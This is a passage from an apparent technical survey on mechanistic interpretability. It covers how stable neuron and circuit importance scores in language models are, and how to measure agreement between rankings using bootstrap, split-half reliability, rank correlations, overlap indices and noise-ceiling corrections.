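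When neurons are redundant, a mask of this kind shows which of them are sufficient to preserve the prediction. With a budget of two in the "an" community, the best choice would be L14:11888 and L5:3846, which preserve the prediction almost perfectly. L12:14182 would rank lower, although it could replace L14:11888 with only a small loss in how well the prediction is preserved. The ranking is good for finding a compact circuit, but a neuron's low rank may only mean that a higher-ranked neuron does the same job.

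### More than one right answer

If several small sets of neurons can each preserve a behaviour, there may be no fact about which of them is "the" circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each part of the network as if it were a complete network, and 85 different parts computed XOR perfectly. On average, each part had more than 500 valid interpretations of what its neurons were computing.

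The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour.

Part of this comes from testing sufficiency without necessity. In the "an" community, L14:11888 and L5:3846 pass the sufficiency test easily, with a divergence of 0.07. Removing both while the other four remain gives a divergence of only 0.65, just below the 0.7 that the study required for necessity. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity would favour a larger group and rule out some of the rival pairs. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers should have to justify what an explanation leaves out. They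 doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, since one extra neuron seems a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Their networks are tiny, and large language models may be more constrained because they perform so many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. The "an" community is one case where it remains, at least for the choice of neurons.

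They also consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and lets someone control it. Several explanations can do both. Whether that is enough for a neuron ranking depends on how the ranking will be used. Someone who wants to shrink the model but keep its grammar could keep either of the good pairs in the "an" community. But removing one good pair wouldn't be enough to stop the model from choosing vowel-initial words after "an", because the four remaining neurons would still produce most of that behavior.

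## How much does one score change with the prompts and settings?

Before comparing two importance scores, a researcher needs to know how consistent each one is. If a score ranks neurons one way on 500 prompts and very differently on 500 similar prompts, no second score can match both rankings. Low stability therefore limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other.

### Where the variation comes from

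A neuron's rank can change for several reasons even when the score and the behaviour under study stay the same. Collecting more prompts of the same kind helps with only some of these reasons.

| What changes | Example | Do more prompts of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | a different 500 agreement sentences | Yes |
| Wording | a different sentence template | No, it takes new templates |
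| Matched inputs | another noun, or noise instead of a new noun | Only with the choice of noun |
| Integration steps | 5 instead of 10 | No |
| Cut-off for the top-k set | top 1% instead of top 10% | No |
| Training seed of the model | different starting weights | No |

The error from too few integration steps is the same every time, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it. In the four-neuron network with $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.5$ and all activations rising together from zero, the gradient for neuron 1 is 1 until the output hits its ceiling two thirds of the way along the path, and 0 after that, so neuron 1's exact score is 0.67. Taking the gradient at the start of each of 5 equal steps gives 0.8, and 10 steps give 0.7. Checking completeness reveals the error, because the scores for neurons 1 and 2 should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2 with 5 steps.

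The effect of the training seed is harder to study because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Neuron 5 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 5 in another. A researcher has to match the neurons first, for example by correlating their activations on the same texts, or compare something that doesn't depend on which neuron is which, such as how many neurons it takes to preserve a behaviour. The seed mattered in Ye's sorting models, where the gradient and ablation rankings agreed fairly well with some seeds and not at all with others.

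### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would change with a new sample of prompts, using only the prompts already at hand:

1. Score every neuron on each of the $N$ prompts separately and store the results.
2. Draw $N$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. On average, about 63% of the original prompts appear at least once.
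3. Average each neuron's stored scores over the drawn prompts, rank the neurons, and record the top-k set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B = 1{,}000$.

Each neuron now has 1,000 ranks. If the middle 95% of them run from 3 to 12, then 3 to 12 is the 95% confidence interval for its rank. The share of resamples in which neuron $j$ enters the top-k set is

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_j^{(b)} \le k\big]$$

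A neuron with a share of 0.98 clearly belongs in the set, while one with 0.55 is close to the cut-off. Computing these shares doesn't require running the model again, because the scores for each prompt are already stored.

For example, suppose removing neuron A lowers the output by 20 on 2 of 100 prompts and has no effect on the other 98. Removing neuron B lowers it by 0.2 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the rest. The means are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so A ranks higher. But A's mean in a resample depends on how often those two prompts are drawn. Neither prompt appears in 13% of resamples, which gives A a mean of 0. In another 27%, only one of them appears, and only once, which gives A a mean of 0.2. A therefore ranks above B in only about 60% of resamples. The 95% interval is 0 to 1.0 for A's mean and 0.28 to 0.32 for B's.

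The resampling has to follow the way the prompts were made. A prompt and its matched input should stay together. If the prompts come from six templates, drawing individual prompts keeps all six in almost every resample, so the interval doesn't account for how the score would change with a new template. Drawing whole templates is better, although six are too few for a precise estimate. The bootstrap also can't correct for luck in the original sample. Some neurons rank at the top partly because their errors happened to be positive, and those errors carry over into every resample. Measuring how far their scores fall requires new prompts.

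*NeuronFuzz* (2026) applies a version of this method to neurons. It looks for neurons associated with harmful inputs by fitting a linear classifier to each resampled training set. For an MLP block with $p$ neurons, it keeps the $\sqrt{p}$ neurons with the largest coefficients, or about 120 if $p$ is 14,336. It then records how often each neuron is kept and whether the sign of its coefficient stays the same. The sign is worth recording for effect scores too, since a neuron that helps in some resamples and hurts in others has no clear average effect.

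In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) bootstrapped the concept labels of neurons in an image classifier. They reported a set of labels for each neuron instead of a single best one, starting with the most frequent label and adding more until the set covered 95 of 100 resamples. One could report the candidates for the most important neuron the same way.

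Another option is to put the uncertainty into the score itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how far each neuron's output points in the same direction as the total output of its MLP block, which isn't the same as its effect on the model's answer. What matters here is how they combine the prompts. They rank neurons by a lower bound on the mean, roughly

$$\text{score}_j = \max\big(0,\; \bar{e}_j - t \cdot \text{SE}_j\big)$$

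where $\bar{e}_j$ is the neuron's mean over prompts, $\text{SE}_j$ is the standard error of that mean, and $t$ is about 1.66 for 100 prompts. With their default settings, neuron A would score 0 and neuron B about 0.27.

This protects against having too few prompts, but it doesn't penalise a neuron for acting on only a few of them. With 10,000 prompts, of which A affects 200, the standard error falls from 0.28 to 0.028, A's score becomes 0.35, and A ranks first again. That seems right if the aim is to estimate the average effect, since a large effect on 2% of prompts does produce a high average. Someone looking for neurons that act on most prompts needs to estimate something else, such as the median effect, which is 0 for A however many prompts there are.

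### Split-half reliability

Split-half reliability describes the stability of the whole ranking with one number. It involves dividing the prompts at random into two halves, scoring every neuron on each half, and correlating the two lists of scores. Because each half has only half of the prompts, this correlation $r$ is lower than it would be between two full-sized samples. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

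$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

The formula follows from treating a neuron's score on one half as its true value plus random error. If the true values have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across neurons and the errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the correlation between the halves is $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2)$. Averaging the halves reduces the error variance to $\sigma_E^2/2$, and substituting this into the ratio gives the formula.

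In the study of pruning for reasoning, the formula raises the correlation for single neurons from 0.059 to 0.11, and the one for groups of about 100 from 0.781 to 0.88. For $n$ times as much data as one half contains, the general version is

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

so single neurons would need about 64 times the data in one half, or 32 times the full dataset, to reach 0.8. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes equally noisy halves and was derived for ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations. It is also best to average over many random splits, since any one of them may be unusual.

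Reliability across all neurons can be low even when the top of the ranking is stable. If most neurons have almost no effect, their order is mostly noise, and they dominate the correlation because there are so many of them. The top-k shares from the bootstrap show whether the ranking of the important neurons is also unstable.

### Instability in circuits made of connections

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* is the most detailed study of these sources of variation. It examines connections between components, such as the one from an attention head to a later MLP block, in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks are indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a date with a later year.

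The researchers first measured the exact effect of patching each connection, which was practical only for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they used attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added its own noise.

Scores vary a lot between individual prompts, but averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. Choosing a set of connections is harder, because connections with similar averages can fall on either side of the cut-off.

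To measure this, the researchers resampled the prompts 100 times and found a circuit each time with a form of integrated gradients. They compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
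|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive because that circuit contained only one connection. The Llama circuits were also small. The one for indirect object identification had 7 connections in the standard setting, so exchanging one of them would lower the index from 1 to 0.75. Many of these circuits also reproduced the model poorly. On indirect object identification and agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from the method failing to find a working circuit.

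The study also tried new datasets from the same generator, and paraphrased prompts for the two tasks other than agreement. Across the five combinations of model and task with all three results, the average index was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise. But results should vary about as much across new datasets as across bootstrap resamples of the same size. The circuits for indirect object identification in Llama 3.2 1B also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something else, such as the amount of data, so the comparison is weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

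Changing the settings could alter a circuit almost completely. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, replacing activations with means and combining prompts with a sum gave a circuit of 28 connections. Using matched-input values and a median instead gave a circuit of 10. The sizes and the index of 0.086 imply that the two circuits shared only 3 connections, so they mostly contained different connections. Changing only the replacement values gave a circuit of 16 and an index of 0.571, which implies that the 28-connection circuit contained all 16 and that these two differed mostly in size.

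The overlap between circuits also depended on the matched inputs. In GPT-2 small, the researchers made these by adding random noise to the prompt, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend testing several strengths and reporting each circuit's average Jaccard index under the bootstrap. Both steps are just as easy for neurons, but the overlaps measured on connections don't predict how stable neurons will be.

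### Wording and templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tried to explain this instability in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also using connections. In two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, they found a circuit for each of four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped at least as much as those chosen by the usual integrated gradients method and reproduced the model about equally well.

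Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a property they prove for conductance. When the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as patching does, but the integrated gradients method may not. In the earlier example of $h^2$ with $h = \alpha^2$, conductance gives a score of 1 and the integrated gradients method gives 0.67. If a second branch contributes $0.8h$ with $h = \alpha$, both methods score it 0.8. The integrated gradients method therefore ranks the second branch above the first, while conductance and patching rank it below. Conductance is more accurate in such cases, but this doesn't prove that its accuracy is why its circuits were more stable.

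Templates made a much larger difference. For agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits formed two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. This seems to conflict with the average index of 0.80 for paraphrases. The results may differ because a circuit found on a whole dataset averages over its wordings, so two datasets that mix wordings can give similar circuits even if no single wording uses either circuit. It is therefore safer to score neurons separately for each template before averaging.

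Scores computed on a single prompt can change with its wording. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports cases where the circuit found on a prompt fails to reproduce the model's answer, but a circuit found on a paraphrase succeeds on the original prompt. The paper attributes this to noisy gradients and to scores that leave out interactions between connections. If so, the model may be using much the same mechanism for both wordings, even though the estimated circuits differ.

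### Single neurons and larger components

Li and Subramani measured stability for single neurons and for larger components in the same models. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

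$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also measured specificity, which is how much more the model's accuracy on a task drops when they remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
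| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Neurons were far less consistent than larger components but much more specific. Larger components are highly consistent partly because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and with integrated gradients they filled nearly all of the 24 places in each circuit. The task circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. A stable ranking can therefore consist of components that the model needs for almost everything.

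A reuse of 4% is low but above chance, since virtually no neurons would appear in half of 1,000 prompts if each prompt selected a random 10%. The 10% cut-off is very loose. It selects at least 23,000 neurons per prompt, while about 200 were enough for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of those 23,000 probably have tiny effects and enter the list by chance. Reuse stayed much lower for neurons at every cut-off from 1% to 30%, but even 1% is over 2,000 neurons, so the study doesn't rule out a small group of top-scoring neurons that is stable across prompts.

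These results compare single prompts, whereas the bootstrap compares averages over many prompts. A neuron's average effect can be precise even if its effect varies a lot between prompts. Low reuse shows that an average ranking describes individual prompts poorly, but it doesn't show that a second set of 1,000 prompts would give a different ranking.

Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in what the model does on each prompt, which more data wouldn't remove. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features, which were only slightly more consistent than neurons. On indirect object identification, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence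 template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

The cut-offs also affected the other results. With integrated gradients, raising the share of neurons per prompt from 10% to 30% lowered the specificity of neuron circuits from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When a neuron had to appear on 85% of prompts instead of half, removing the circuit caused between 5 and 19 points of extra damage, down from about 51. A result reported at only one cut-off could therefore look much stronger or weaker than it would at another.

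Other results for neurons range from quite stable to almost random. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated circuit discovery with five random seeds in two protein language models, without retraining them. In one, 83% of the attention heads that any run selected appeared in at least four runs, compared with 36% of neurons. In the other, the figures were 82% and 18%. The stable neurons overlapped 80% to 84% with the highest-scoring ones, which suggests that much of the instability is among neurons that score near the cut-off.

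*NeST* (2026) found more stable sets of "safety neurons", which it chose by training a classifier on neuron activations. Sets from different classifier seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.77, and the index stayed above 0.9 for most models when the dataset of harmful prompts changed. But this method measures what neurons respond to, not their effect on the output.

The least stable result comes from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), which looked for neurons that cause a model to repeat itself endlessly. The researchers generated several loops from the same prompt with different random seeds, and ranked all the neurons in one layer for each loop. The average rank correlation between loops was 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in a larger one. The overlap between the top 100 neurons was 0.097 and 0.205, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance in a layer of 10,000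 neurons. The researchers used the rankings only to suggest candidates, and chose which neurons to edit by testing the edits on full generations and held-out prompts.

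## How should agreement between scores be measured?

Suppose two scores rank the neurons of a language model on the same task, and the correlation between them is 0.5. One score may estimate the effect badly, the two may estimate different effects, or both may be too noisy to correlate more strongly. The correlation could also overstate the true agreement, because both formulas may contain the neuron's activation. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to choose which scores to compare, which coefficient to use and what value to expect by chance.

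### Which scores are worth comparing

Psychologists have a similar problem with data analysis. In a multiverse analysis, they name one quantity to estimate, run every reasonable version of the analysis, and look at how much the results vary. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) objects that researchers rarely explain why they consider the versions equally reasonable. It describes three ways versions can fail to be equivalent, and each has a counterpart among neuron scores.

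| Difference | Example with neuron scores |
|---|---|
| One version measures the same thing less accurately | taking the gradient before the activation function instead of after it |
| The versions estimate different effects | single removal and the Shapley value |
| One version is less precise | 10 prompts and 1,000 prompts |

Mixing better and worse versions can hide the right answer. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 versions. If one option is clearly better for each decision, only one of the 32 versions has the better option for all five, so an average over all of them means very little. When it is unclear whether two options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running both but treating the comparison as exploratory.

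A reasonable alternative neuron score should aim to measure the same effect and differ in one identifiable choice, so that any disagreement comes from that choice. It also shouldn't be known in advance to be worse. Comparing a fast estimate with exact ablation is still useful, but as a test of the estimate's accuracy.

For example, combining three reference values, three output measures and two gradient rules gives 18 scores and 153 pairs of scores, of which only 45 differ in a single choice. In 9 of the 45, only the gradient rule differs, so any disagreement comes from estimation error. In the other 36, the reference value or output measure differs, so the comparison shows how much the ranking depends on which effect is being measured.

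*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compared scores by changing one choice at a time. In one comparison, every score was the size of the activation multiplied by the size of a gradient, and only the quantity whose gradient was taken changed: the log probability of the model's top prediction, the log probability of the actual next token, or the gap between the top two predictions. The prompts and the rule for selecting neurons stayed the same.

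A pilot study can help when it's unclear whether two estimators are equivalent. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* describes running all versions on part of the data and keeping those that meet a criterion chosen beforehand. For neurons, the criterion could be a correlation of at least 0.9 with exact patching on a few hundred neurons. The criterion shouldn't be agreement with the other scores, since selecting scores for their agreement would guarantee that they agree.

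### Scores that share an ingredient

The scores "gradient times activation" and "activation size times output length" both contain the activation, so a neuron with a very large activation tends to rank high on both, whatever its gradient or output length.

Consider two scores $s = |h|\,u$ and $t = |h|\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to each other and to $h$. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If $\log|h|$ has variance $\sigma_h^2$ across neurons, and $\log u$ and $\log v$ each have variance $\sigma_u^2$, then

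$$\text{corr}(\log s, \log t) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

The agreement comes entirely from the activation. The correlation is 0.5 when the variances are equal and 0.8 when activations have four times the variance of the other factors.

Some scores are guaranteed to agree because of how they are defined. *NEAT* (2025) lists several simple scores, including a neuron's activation size and that size divided by the rank of the target token in the model's predictions. On a single prompt, that rank is the same for every neuron, so both scores must order the neurons identically, and their agreement is not evidence for either one.

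Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, give a less obvious example using rows of weight matrices instead of MLP neurons. They compared three simple scores, based on weight size, weight size times input size, and average output. When they used each score to select 30% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B, the average Jaccard index was about 0.72 in the attention matrices and 0.44 in the MLP matrices. They think that weight size drives all three rankings in attention. In Qwen3 8B, where no statistic seems to dominate in this way, the average was about 0.49 in attention and 0.37 in the MLP matrices.

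Scores that share an ingredient can still disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared scores for a model's input features. On data about criminal defendants, gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, but disagreed strongly with the plain gradient, even though it contains that gradient. On news articles, gradient times input and the plain gradient shared 61% of their top 11 words. Which ingredient affects a score most depends on how much each one varies in the data.

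One can estimate how much of the agreement comes from the activation by leaving each neuron's activation in place, shuffling the other factor among neurons in the same layer, and recomputing the correlation. In the equal-variance example, the correlation would stay near 0.5. Two scores that share the activation provide less independent evidence than their correlation suggests, though the activation may well belong in both, since setting a neuron to zero removes its whole activation.

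### Correlation over all neurons

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two scores of neuron $i$, for $n$ neurons. The Pearson correlation compares the values themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

A few extreme neurons can determine the Pearson correlation between two scores. Suppose the two scores are unrelated across 999 of 1,000 neurons, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the remaining neuron scores 100 on both, the correlation across all 1,000 is about 0.91.

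Spearman's correlation avoids this by replacing every score with its rank and calculating the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, looks at pairs of neurons and counts how many are in the same order under both scores ($C$) and how many are in the opposite order ($D$). Without ties, the formulas are

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

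where $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks.

Both can be nearly perfect when two scores choose completely different neurons. Suppose two scores rank 1,000 neurons identically, except that the neurons at ranks 1 to 10 have exchanged places with those at ranks 11 to 20. Twenty neurons have moved by 10 places each, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2{,}000$ and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 999{,}999} = 0.99999$$

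Only 100 of the 499,500 pairs have changed order, which makes $\tau$ 0.9996. Yet the two top-10 sets have no neuron in common.

The opposite problem is also likely. Two scores can agree well about the important neurons, but noise in the order of the many unimportant ones can hide that agreement. The same noise lowers reliability.

Ties need attention because many neuron scores are exactly zero. Direct logit attribution, for instance, gives zero to every neuron at an earlier token position. Suppose two scores give zero to the same 900 of 1,000 neurons and put the other 100 in unrelated orders. If a program sorts tied neurons by their index, the 900 appear in the same order in both lists and $\tau$ is 0.99. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.18 on average. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found the same kind of inflation in search-engine rankings with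 ties broken by document number.

There are two standard ways to handle ties. $\tau_a$ averages the correlation over all random tie-breaks and is meant for comparing a ranking with a trusted reference. When neither ranking is a reference, $\tau_b$ corrects for the information lost to ties. In the example, $\tau_b$ is 0.95 because the scores agree about which neurons get zero. A researcher interested in the other 100 neurons should therefore also calculate the correlation among those alone, which would be close to zero.

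### Agreement at the top

Someone who wants a short list of neurons can compare the two top-k sets $A$ and $B$ directly:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k} \qquad\qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{\text{overlap}}{2 - \text{overlap}}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is lower than the overlap unless the sets are identical or have no members in common. Two sets that share half of their members have an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, so readers need to know which one a result refers to.

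Neither measure accounts for order within the sets or how narrowly a neuron missed the cut-off. In the example with exchanged ranks, the overlap is 0 for the top 10 and 1 for the top 20. Reporting the overlap at several values of $k$ would show how it depends on the cut-off.

Rank-biased overlap combines all the values of $k$. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for search results, where two lists may be incomplete and the highest ranks matter most. If $o_d$ is the overlap between the top $d$ items, then

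$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, o_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. Depths 1 to 10 carry 65% of the weight when $p$ is 0.9 but only 18% when $p$ is 0.98. The example with exchanged ranks therefore gets 0.25 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.76 when $p$ is 0.98, so a result is hard to interpret without the value of $p$.

### The measures of Krishna and colleagues

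Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the raw values from different methods weren't comparable. For example, one method might produce the coefficients of a linear model, while another divides up the predicted probability.

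The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four use the top-k sets, chosen by the size of the score without regard to its sign. An example with $k = 4$ shows how they differ:

| Rank | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neuron 1 (+) | neuron 1 (+) |
| 2 | neuron 2 (+) | neuron 2 (−) |
| 3 | neuron 3 (−) | neuron 5 (+) |
| 4 | neuron 4 (+) | neuron 3 (−) |

- Feature agreement is the top-k overlap. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are in both sets, so it is 0.75.
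- Rank agreement counts only shared neurons with the same rank. Neurons 1 and 2 qualify, giving 0.5.
- Sign agreement counts only shared neurons with the same sign. Neurons 1 and 3 qualify, again giving 0.5.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and sign, which leaves only neuron 1 and gives 0.25.

The remaining two measures apply to any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's $\rho$, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Without ties, pairwise agreement equals $(1 + \tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so it is 0.5 for unrelated scores.

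Rank agreement is too strict for most work on neurons. If one score puts an extra neuron first and the rest of the list moves down by one, rank agreement is zero even though the two sets of top neurons are almost identical. Sign agreement combines the overlap between the sets with the share of common neurons whose signs match. A value of 0.4 could mean 40% overlap with all signs matching, or 80% overlap with half of them matching. Reporting the two numbers separately removes this ambiguity. Comparing signs is not meaningful if one of the scores takes absolute values.

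In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### More than two scores

Kendall's $W$ summarises the agreement among $m$ scores. If $R_i$ is the sum of neuron $i$'s ranks under all of them, then without ties

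$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)} = \frac{1 + (m-1)\,\bar\rho}{m}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of scores. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings it is about $1/m$, so a value of 0.33 for three scores is no evidence of agreement.

$W$ also doesn't show which scores agree. Suppose two of three scores are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them. The pairwise correlations are 1, 0 and 0, and $W$ is 0.56. $W$ would also be 0.56 if every pair had a correlation of 0.33. Listing the pairwise correlations next to $W$ distinguishes these cases.

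### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random top-k sets drawn from $n$ neurons share $k^2/n$ neurons on average. For the top 100 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, that is

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{14{,}336} \approx 0.7$$

Only about one in 200 pairs of random lists would share four or more neurons. A 4% overlap can therefore be clear statistical evidence that two scores are related, even though they disagree about 96% of the list.

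Chance produces much more overlap between large selections than between small ones. If each score selects a random 30% of the neurons, about 9% are in both sets and 51% are in at least one, so the Jaccard index is $0.09/0.51$, or about 0.18. An index of 0.2 is therefore barely above chance for a top 30%, though it would be far above chance for a top 100.

On the defendant data, Krishna and colleagues found that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures. This may partly reflect the high values these two measures take by chance. They compared the top 5 of only 7 features, where random lists have an average overlap of 0.71, and random rankings agree on half of all pairs on average.

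One solution is to rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and identical sets are 1, as Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed for comparing selected features:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

An overlap of 0.65 becomes 0.5 when each set contains 30% of the neurons, but hardly changes for a top 100 of 14,336.

### The noise ceiling

Random error lowers the correlation between two scores even if they measure exactly the same thing. A score's reliability, which split-half tests estimate, is the share of its variance that comes from true values instead of this error. If the errors are independent, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between the scores, so

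$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

Since $r_{\text{true}}$ is at most 1, the observed correlation can't on average be higher than the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. Neuroscientists call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* calculates it in the same way, estimating each reliability from random halves of the participants.

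With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. An observed correlation of 0.5 is then fairly close to the maximum. Dividing it by the ceiling gives Spearman's correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{0.5}{0.63} \approx 0.79$$

Using more prompts raises the ceiling on the correlation between scores, but using more neurons doesn't. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) makes the equivalent point about psychological tests, where people correspond to neurons and repeated trials to prompts. In a simulation with 200 people and a typical number of trials, the estimated correlation was 0.33 when the true correlation was 0.78. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a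 correlation estimated from few prompts can easily be very precise and still far too low.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The errors are independent.** If both scores use the same prompts, an unusual prompt can raise a neuron's score on both. In the worst case, the true values are unrelated, the errors are identical, and both reliabilities are 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.5, and the correction raises it to 1.
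- **The reliabilities apply to the same kind and number of prompts as the correlation.** A reliability from 1,000 prompts is too high for scores based on 100.
- **The errors are random.** A bias that repeats on every set of prompts, such as a gradient that is always zero because of saturation, counts as part of the true value. The corrected correlation therefore estimates how far two scores would agree with unlimited prompts, which isn't the same as how far either agrees with the target effect.
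- **The relationship suits a correlation of values.** The formula comes from the Pearson correlation. Researchers also apply it to rank correlations, as in *The reliability paradox*, but it is then only an approximation.

A simple change to the calculation deals with shared prompts. Divide the prompts into halves 1 and 2, compute scores $X$ and $Y$ on each, and correlate $X$ from one half with $Y$ from the other:

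$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\text{corr}(X_1, Y_2)}{\sqrt{\text{corr}(X_1, X_2)\;\text{corr}(Y_1, Y_2)}}$$

Every correlation here uses scores from half the prompts, so the reliabilities don't need the Spearman-Brown adjustment. As before, averaging over many random splits is best.

The correction also treats the reliabilities as exact, although they are estimates. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that includes this uncertainty. With standard errors $s_r$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the observed correlation and the two reliabilities, it is

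$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_r^2}{\text{rel}_1\,\text{rel}_2} + \frac{r^2}{4\,\text{rel}_1\,\text{rel}_2}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{\text{rel}_1^2} + \frac{s_2^2}{\text{rel}_2^2}\right)}$$

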